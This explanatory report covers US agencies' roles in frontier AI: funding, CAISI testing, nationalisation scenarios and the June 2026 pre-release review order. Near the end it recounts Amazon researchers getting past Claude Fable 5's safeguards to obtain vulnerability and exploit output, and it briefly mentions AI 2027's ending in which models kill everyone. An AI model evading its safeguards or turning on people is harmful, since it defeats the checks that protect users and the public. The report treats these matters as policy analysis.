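# The Role of US Government Agencies in the Future Development of Advanced AI

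## What would it mean for the US government to develop advanced AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build these models. The federal government pays for research, buys finished products, tests some models before release and, since November 2025, has run a programme that applies AI to science in its own laboratories. When people talk about the government "developing AI", they could mean any of these activities, or something that does not yet exist, such as a federal laboratory that trains a model to rival the companies' best. These arrangements differ in who decides what a model is for and who holds it once it is finished.

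### What a frontier model takes

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next guess comes closer. The computer repeats this trillions of times. In later stages, developers set the model tasks, such as writing a program that must run, and reinforce whatever worked. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

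Training compute is the total number of calculations in this process, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that figure. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days if they never idled, but in practice they would take much longer.

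A developer of advanced AI needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that work as one machine, and enough electricity to run and cool them. It needs training data, including text and images from the web, licensed archives, and problems and answers written by paid experts. It also needs researchers who know which designs are worth an expensive training run and what to do when a run goes wrong.

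Private firms supply nearly everything needed to develop advanced AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Technology companies own or rent the data centres and employ the researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this is unusual for such a strategically important technology, since the state had a large part in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. She also cites a forecast that, even with limits on energy, data and chip manufacturing, developers could by 2030 train models with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If the forecast is roughly right, a government that started from nothing would have to catch up with companies that are advancing quickly, and it would need the same suppliers as they do.

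### Six roles

The government can act as funder, customer, reviewer, part-owner, director of private work, or developer in its own facilities.

A funder pays for other people's research and has little say over what anyone later builds with the results. The National Science Foundation, which awards grants to universities, describes itself on its page *Super Intelligence* as a major federal funder of AI research.

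A customer pays to use a model that a company has already designed. For example, the federal portal America.gov, where people can ask about government services in plain language, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

As a reviewer, the government examines models and reports on what they can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The companies participate voluntarily. President Biden's executive order had required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration revoked it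 in January 2025.

Part-ownership means that the government holds shares in a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, gives two examples. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, while OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity.

If the government directed private work, it would set the goal and priorities, and company staff would do the work on company premises. No frontier model has yet been developed this way, but an existing law gives the government some power to direct companies. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept certain contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act might cover frontier AI, but adds that lawyers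 dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The US government would be an AI developer in the full sense if it trained models on machines it controlled. The closest existing effort is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science. The order that launched it required the department to identify national laboratory supercomputers and cloud-based training environments that could support the mission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The mission's stated aim is scientific research, which is narrower than building a general-purpose frontier model.

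In the first four roles, someone outside government normally chooses what to train and keeps the weights. When the government directs private work, it chooses what to train, but the company may still keep the weights. The government controls both only when it trains models in its own facilities. Strictly speaking, then, the US government develops advanced AI only in the last two roles, and almost all federal activity up to late 2026 falls within the first four.

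The government can easily hold several of these roles at once. Google and xAI supply the models behind America.gov, and both have agreed to let CAISI test their work, so the government is already both a customer and a reviewer of the same two firms. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the Genesis Mission brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the national laboratories, which makes the government developer, funder and customer within one programme. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm institutional separation between the roles. The problem exists even without government shareholdings, because an administration whose public portal depends on a model already has some reason to dislike a bad test result for that model.

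### Which agency controls what

No agency holds everything a frontier project would need, and the pieces sit under different chiefs and different committees of Congress.

The Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. Contractors, many of them universities, run nearly all of these laboratories, so even scientists working in government-owned facilities are usually paid by an outside employer.

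The Commerce Department licenses exports, so it can restrict which countries buy advanced AI chips. It also houses CAISI, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now formally called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published in La Nación.

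CAISI's chain of command is less clear than the organisation chart suggests. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISI staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both suggest closer ties between CAISI and the White House.

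The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the executive branch now also calls the Department of War) controls military purchasing and a large research budget. It can offer a company steady demand on a scale few civilian agencies could match. The intelligence agencies have secret information about foreign AI programmes and long experience protecting classified networks. Their coordinator, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Hindustan Times covered its creation in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

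The White House offices have small staffs and no laboratories. Their power comes from writing the president's orders and settling disputes between departments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, drafts AI policy, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates the defence of computer networks. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Secretary invited both men to help manage CAISI, according to The Information.

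Congress appropriates money and writes statutes. When Kratsios wanted a single national AI standard to replace state laws, he had to ask congressional leaders to pass a proposal, as Fox News reported in *White House unveils its first national AI framework*. An executive order can redirect people and funds that an agency already has, but it cannot appropriate money for a new programme. Presidents routinely acknowledge this limit in a closing clause that makes their orders "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress could also restrict AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) links the plan to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

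### Words for capability and words for control

Two families of terms run through the debate. One describes what a system can do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, though, and Hastings-Woodhouse requires AGI to match or exceed human capabilities in *all* cognitive areas. A system that proved theorems and wrote software better than most professionals, but could not stay on track through a months-long project, would not qualify under her definition, though it might under a looser one. A federal programme to build AGI would have no fixed endpoint until its charter defined the term.

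Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is usually described as a still-theoretical stage after AGI, as in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

The other group of terms describes who is in charge. Nationalisation is the transfer of private companies or their assets to government ownership. Soft nationalisation is growing government control over companies that remain privately owned. Kalash uses "nationalisation" for much of what is defined here as soft nationalisation. He links the outright seizure of leading companies to an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and thinks it unlikely in most democracies. But he counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and security vetoes as the beginnings of nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI "has already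 begun". He is right that government control can grow without a dramatic transfer of ownership, but his definition is too broad to be much use. The American aircraft industry has had subsidies, military orders and export controls for generations, and its manufacturers are still private companies.

A national project is a frontier AI programme that the US government directs, whoever owns the facilities. A centralised project is a national project that brings all or nearly all US frontier development into one organisation. If the Energy Department trained a frontier model at a national laboratory while OpenAI and Google continued their own frontier development, that would be a national project but not a centralised one. Hastings-Woodhouse studies the centralised version, which she places at the extreme end of possible government control. She takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable.

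The government could also centralise AI development without taking ownership of AI companies. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing capacity that nobody outside its project could carry out a frontier training run. The result would be close to nationalisation, even though the companies' ownership would not change.

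### "Super Intelligence" as an official label

The term "super intelligence" also needs care, because the federal government now uses it to mean artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Hindustan Times printed the order's full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

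The order's opening section makes a claim about capability, describing today's frontier systems as increasingly "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But section 3 defines SI exactly as federal law already defined "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and chess programs both meet this definition. On Mondaq's legal reading, the order changes the vocabulary but not the range of technologies under federal law.

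The renaming had more to do with persuasion than with measurement. Trump told reporters that "artificial" was the wrong word for something so powerful, and Hindustan Times described the new name as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the time, 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

Agencies were quick to adopt the new name. NIST modified *Super intelligence* (2017), a general topic page that had gone online nine years before the order, the day after Trump signed. Senior NASA officials pressed staff to speed up the renaming, according to internal documents and recordings that Dinner (2026) described in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Vanderbilt is a founding member of a Southeast Regional Superintelligence Computing Consortium, which the White House announced in October, according to the university's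 *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026). Universities are therefore using the label too, though the consortium's name is not evidence that anyone there has built a superintelligence.

Some people outside government use the new term as a claim about capability, which adds to the confusion. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explains why the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November 2026. Unlike the government, he uses SI to mean persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along several dimensions, and he expressly distinguishes it from chess engines and spam filters. He may be right about how strong the newest models are, but that depends on tests of the models, and the order's definition has no bearing on it.

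The confusion could have legal consequences. The Sanders and Casar proposal to ban superintelligence treats it as one type of AI. If a court applied the definition in Trump's order to such a ban, the ban would cover nearly every AI product on sale. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose wording for a new statutory definition. The existing definition applies until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress replaces it.

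## How could a government AI project come about?

At the end of 2026 the US government was not directing the development of any frontier model. Writers on AI policy have described several ways this could change, but no agency has adopted any of them as a plan. Some of these scenarios are forecasts, one is a recommendation to Congress and one is a work of fiction. They differ most on whether the leading companies would remain separate competitors.

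| Scenario | Trigger | First government act | What happens to the companies | Who ends up in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged "Project" | Officials conclude that superintelligence is close | A joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts | Leading laboratories merge, nominally by choice | A government chain of command |
| Crash programme | Fear that China will reach AGI first | Congress creates and funds a programme | They stay private and work under long contracts | Unsettled, though the executive branch signs the contracts |
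| Soft nationalisation | A series of separate security scares | A modest control, such as an official posted inside each company | They stay private but lose freedom step by step | Executives, within limits that officials set |
| One favoured company | One company's model proves valuable for cyberwarfare | A Pentagon contract with that company | The leader absorbs its rivals' computing power | A committee of executives and officials |
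| Allied partnership | Democracies decide to pool their resources against a common rival | A pact between the United States and its allies | Firms from several countries join one venture | Washington, with some say for its partners |

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known forecast is in *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). It predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects each year's models to convince more scientists and officials that AGI is close, until most of them believe it. He then expects a model to do something frightening, such as helping a novice make a bioweapon or breaking into critical computer systems by itself. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories could finally move Congress to act.

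The government could start an AI project without seizing private property. Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between the large cloud providers, the AI laboratories and the government, which he compares to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In his scenario, the laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Final authority would pass from chief executives to a government chain of command, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the senior officials. Once the initial danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian versions of the technology, much as Boeing built airliners after bombers.

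Aschenbrenner uses the US response to Covid as his model for how quickly a government AI project could come about. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. This is good evidence that the government can spend quickly when officials are frightened, but weaker evidence that AI companies would merge. The government ordered Covid vaccines in advance and helped pay for some of them, but Pfizer and Moderna remained separate, competing companies.

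Aschenbrenner says his main claim is about what will happen, whether or not it is good. Yet most of the chapter explains why private companies could not protect model weights from foreign spies and should not control such a powerful weapon. Those are reasons for officials to act, but they don't show that officials will, since officials often fail to act on good reasons. He partly concedes this when he predicts that the government will be very late.

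### A crash programme begun by Congress

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains.

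In one scenario, Congress would first pass a law allowing the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money. The Pentagon would give the project's orders a "DX" rating, the highest priority in federal purchasing, so suppliers would have to fill them before other customers' orders.

The Commission's proposal falls short of the Manhattan Project label. During the Second World War, the government owned the plants that made the bomb material, even where contractors ran them. The Commission mostly proposed to buy more from private companies and give them priority. It did not name an agency to run the programme or settle who would hold the finished model's weights. According to a news report reproduced in the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, the Commission stressed public-private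 partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies.

The recommendation is not binding, and Congress has not created the programme. If it did, the next president would find the programme harder to cancel than the Genesis Mission, which is based on a presidential order.

### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, responded to Aschenbrenner later in 2024. They expect the government to increase its control over the companies gradually as its security worries grow, with no single founding moment. They think it will turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

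"The Role of US Government Agencies in the Future Development of Advanced AI" lists thirteen kinds of control, each with mild and severe versions. An agency that wanted oversight might start by asking for data regularly, then carry out inspections, and finally post permanent officials inside the laboratory, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. An agency worried about training could require companies to report large training runs, then to seek approval for them, and then to hold a licence. Controls on staff could begin with security clearances and extend to limits on foreign travel.

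Cheng and Katzke illustrate the idea with three invented cases. In early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, so the US government restricts where key researchers may work and places liaisons in the laboratories. In late 2029, US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and the government demands security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. In 2035, a biotech start-up's AI system makes it easy to design bioweapons, so the government buys the company and bans private research into the technique. Even in this case, the large AI developers remain privately owned.

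They had three reasons for thinking that the government would not consolidate frontier AI, and the reasons have aged differently.

One was ideological. They argued that American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and that nationalisation would require a massive change of outlook. This argument now looks weaker, because free-market principle alone will not restrain the Trump administration. The administration did revoke President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs, which fits their view. But it also took a stake in Intel, and in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. *Fortune*'s AI editor described the threat as a kind of "soft nationalization" (Cassel, *Sam Altman wonders*).

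Another reason was the companies' size. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and Nvidia about $3 trillion, and the big companies had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business. This reason has grown stronger, as Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. It has always applied less to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the government could in principle take over either of them without breaking up a larger corporation, though both rely heavily on other firms' data centres.

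Their remaining reason, which has held up best, was that the government could get what it wanted with much less trouble. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI. The next day OpenAI published a blueprint that would make a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would also write several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states, so the company would benefit from having a single set of rules to follow. When a leading developer offers the government stronger oversight, the government has less reason to take over the developer.

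Two years of mild measures cannot settle the matter, however, because the government has not yet had the kind of scare Aschenbrenner describes. If officials came to believe that a company was months away from superintelligence, they might care little about share prices or legal obstacles. When readers raised this objection, the reply was that control does not require ownership, and that government involvement would probably grow over two to five years. Officials would try many of the weaker controls during that time, and whether these worked would probably determine whether the government took full control.

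### One favoured company

Instead of merging the laboratories, the government could back whichever one is ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions this as one form a national project could take. The most detailed version is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

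In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, under a contract with a DX rating. By January 2027 about 50 officials know what the company's newest model, Agent-2, can do. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. The administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities.

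Someone in the government then suggests nationalising OpenBrain. A staffer drafts a memo for the president, with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalisation would destroy the source of the country's success. He only adds security requirements to the contract, and these come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

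A summary of AI 2027 outlines the story's two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the government deploys its models throughout the military, and the models eventually kill everyone. In the other, the United States combines its leading projects. In a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A committee of company leaders and officials then controls a superintelligence. In a Lawfare podcast, an AI 2027 author singled out the president among the committee's government members.

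OpenBrain's legal ownership barely matters in *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the government would push AI companies towards the position of defence contractors without fully nationalising them. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he put them in the same category as uranium miners. *AI 2027* also argues that OpenBrain works so hard to please the White House because Congress and the courts would be too slow to stop the company, so the executive branch is almost the only body that could.

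A detailed story tends to feel more probable than it is, since each added detail also has to come true. *AI 2027* states that its authors are "not at all confident" about the type of Pentagon contract and picked one to be concrete. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for an AI that can do any coding task by a year and a half. Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is not meant as a forecast. He told Lawfare that it basically assumes the government does what he and his coauthors recommend.

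The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 also gives some reason to doubt that it would back a single developer. When it had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, it signed an agreement with OpenAI, which it could do because it had more than one company to choose from. A government that helped one developer absorb all the others would give up that advantage and need some other form of leverage over the remaining company, such as the committee in *AI 2027*.

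### An allied partnership

Aschenbrenner would like his Project to include other democracies. *Situational Awareness* proposes an inner circle of Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their wider industry. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Each country promised not to use the weapons against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A similar clause on superintelligence would give each partner a veto over its most dangerous uses.

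The companies would work in a joint venture with the governments, and the allies would contribute researchers, equipment and money. Aschenbrenner also imagines a larger group of countries outside this coalition, some of them not democracies. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dangerous applications.

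The partners would formally share control, but Aschenbrenner also wants the data centres built in the United States, so the US government would have physical possession of the machines and probably of the weights. An ally's veto would then work only if the US government chose to respect it. His list of partners also leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

This is the least developed of the five routes. Barnett and Scher leave open which countries would join and what would persuade them. Their examples of possible inducements range from access to AI capabilities to the threat of sanctions. They also ask whether a public-private partnership set up to preserve the American lead might become a fully nationalised project once the government decided to seek military dominance.

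### How other states might react

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. In their "US National Project" scenario, the US government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development, races to build AI far smarter than human experts, and tries to stop other countries from advancing. One possible goal is a military advantage so large that no other country could resist it.

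The two researchers expect such a project to alarm other governments, especially if it looked like a Manhattan Project or the US government described it as one. China might respond by joining the race in earnest or by threatening to sabotage American development. The possible failures they list include a Russian threat of nuclear war, mutual sabotage, and escalation to war between the United States and China. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under the present light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements, and they prefer a halt, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers of the alternatives.

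A state that expects a rival's project to leave it defenceless has a reason to act early, as in preventive wars, because its position weakens every month it waits. This is true even if superintelligence would not deliver such an advantage, as long as the state believes it would. Its reaction therefore depends a good deal on what it can see of the project, and the chips in a frontier training run are too numerous to hide easily. Barnett and Scher allow, however, that American secrecy might keep China from knowing enough to start a war.

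On this reasoning, a crash programme would be unusually provocative, since a public vote in Congress would reveal its start date and budget to Beijing. Soft nationalisation would involve no single event for Beijing to react to. But *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China steals OpenBrain's model weights, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both sides reposition forces around Taiwan, all while OpenBrain is still a private company. If that scenario is realistic, Washington could not reassure its rivals just by leaving AI companies private, because the rivals would be reacting to what the models can do.

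### Aschenbrenner's dates and the record so far

Aschenbrenner expected people in the Pentagon and in congressional briefings to be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The Commission put a version of that question to Congress earlier, in November 2024, within months of his essay. By early 2026, technology executives were discussing nationalisation in public.

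On 28 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on X about his company's new agreement with the Pentagon. Futurism reported that he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". But when users asked whether the government might nationalise OpenAI or other AI development, he replied that he did not know and that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He added that he thought a close partnership between governments and AI companies was important, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

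These remarks are weak evidence about what the government will do. Altman was defending a contract that he admitted was rushed. He said OpenAI had signed quickly to calm the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) noted that the dispute had raised the prospect of the government nationalising an AI laboratory. Altman therefore had good reason to sound friendly to the government while treating nationalisation as remote. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned more bluntly that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Elon Musk called this a "good point".

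Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that in April 2026, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about model security before Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Aschenbrenner had named autonomous hacking as one of the developments that might alarm the US government.

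Officials' aims, however, differed from those in Aschenbrenner's account. The Pentagon fought with Anthropic over how the military could use a finished model, and Vance and Bessent asked about security. The government did not try to decide what the companies should train next in either case. By December 2026, no leading laboratories had merged into a federal project, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for one. Aschenbrenner's forecast for the Project runs to 2028, so that part could still prove correct.

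Most of these writers express their expectations in words rather than percentages. Aschenbrenner calls the Project "inevitable". Barnett and Scher write that "it is likely the US Government pursues such a strategy", while Cheng and Katzke call consolidation "legally, politically, and practically unlikely". Alexander writes that "we don't predict they'll get fully nationalized". The forecasting site Manifold has hosted at least one betting market on a US Manhattan-like project. A commenter on the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) linked to it and mentioned its "small trading volume", which makes its price a poor guide to probability.

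The verbal forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Aschenbrenner's Project could be a joint venture of private contractors, and Cheng and Katzke might well call that soft nationalisation. They do disagree about whether the companies would merge. A forecasting question could test this directly, for example whether at least two of the leading US developers will be training frontier models in a single programme under a federal official by the end of 2028.

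## How do agencies already influence the release of frontier models?

A company can release a frontier model in the United States without a federal licence. In the summer of 2026, however, security concerns in Washington interrupted one major launch and delayed another, and the government set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models before release.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump created that process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The decision depends on classified tests of how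 well the model can hack.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and officials choose together. Hospitals, banks and utilities could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get access to it. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe.

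The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall below its threshold. The order also provides no procedure for objections. The NSA has no veto, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him. They argued that the draft's 90-day review window would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical, but the signed order's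 shorter window is a large concession. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and had submitted its next major model, Astra, for review by early September. A 90-day wait could have lasted longer than the time between GPT-5.6's release and Astra's submission.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for turning the order into a working framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore know the steps in the June order, but not what score makes a model "covered" or who the trusted partners are.

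### Testing at CAISI

The government was testing frontier models well before the June order. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has worked under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In spring 2026 it renegotiated those agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major US frontier labs, but Meta is not among them.

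CAISI's tests are broader than the NSA's and look for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. When a model refuses to write attack code, evaluators learn only that its safeguards worked that time, not what it could do for someone who got past them or stole the weights. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

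By the spring, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published a few of its findings, including a critical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. But when a US company submits a model under the new framework, neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

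CAISI cannot legally stop a launch. No statute establishes the office, so an administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. It is also exposed to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. The June order then gave the lead on the new framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They only have to consult Commerce, through CAISI's parent agency.

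### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, and both were offline three days later. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person could access the models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not require Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended both models for all customers, as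 it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that Commerce had issued the directive, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to check. The government's case is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

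Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had first complained to the White House, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. He also said no other department had reviewed the letter because the rules did not require it. Anthropic, however, says CAISI researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which, if accurate, means the office Kessler cited thought well of safeguards that Commerce considered inadequate.

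The legal basis was also weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

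A more basic question is whether a model's answer counts as an export at all. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights or code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory might collect enormous numbers of answers and train its own model to imitate Fable, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules exempt finished programs from this kind of control. That reply seems good for ordinary customers, but it does not help Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since access to weights probably is a release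 of technology.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked Commerce on 18 June to identify its legal authority. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

The episode ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

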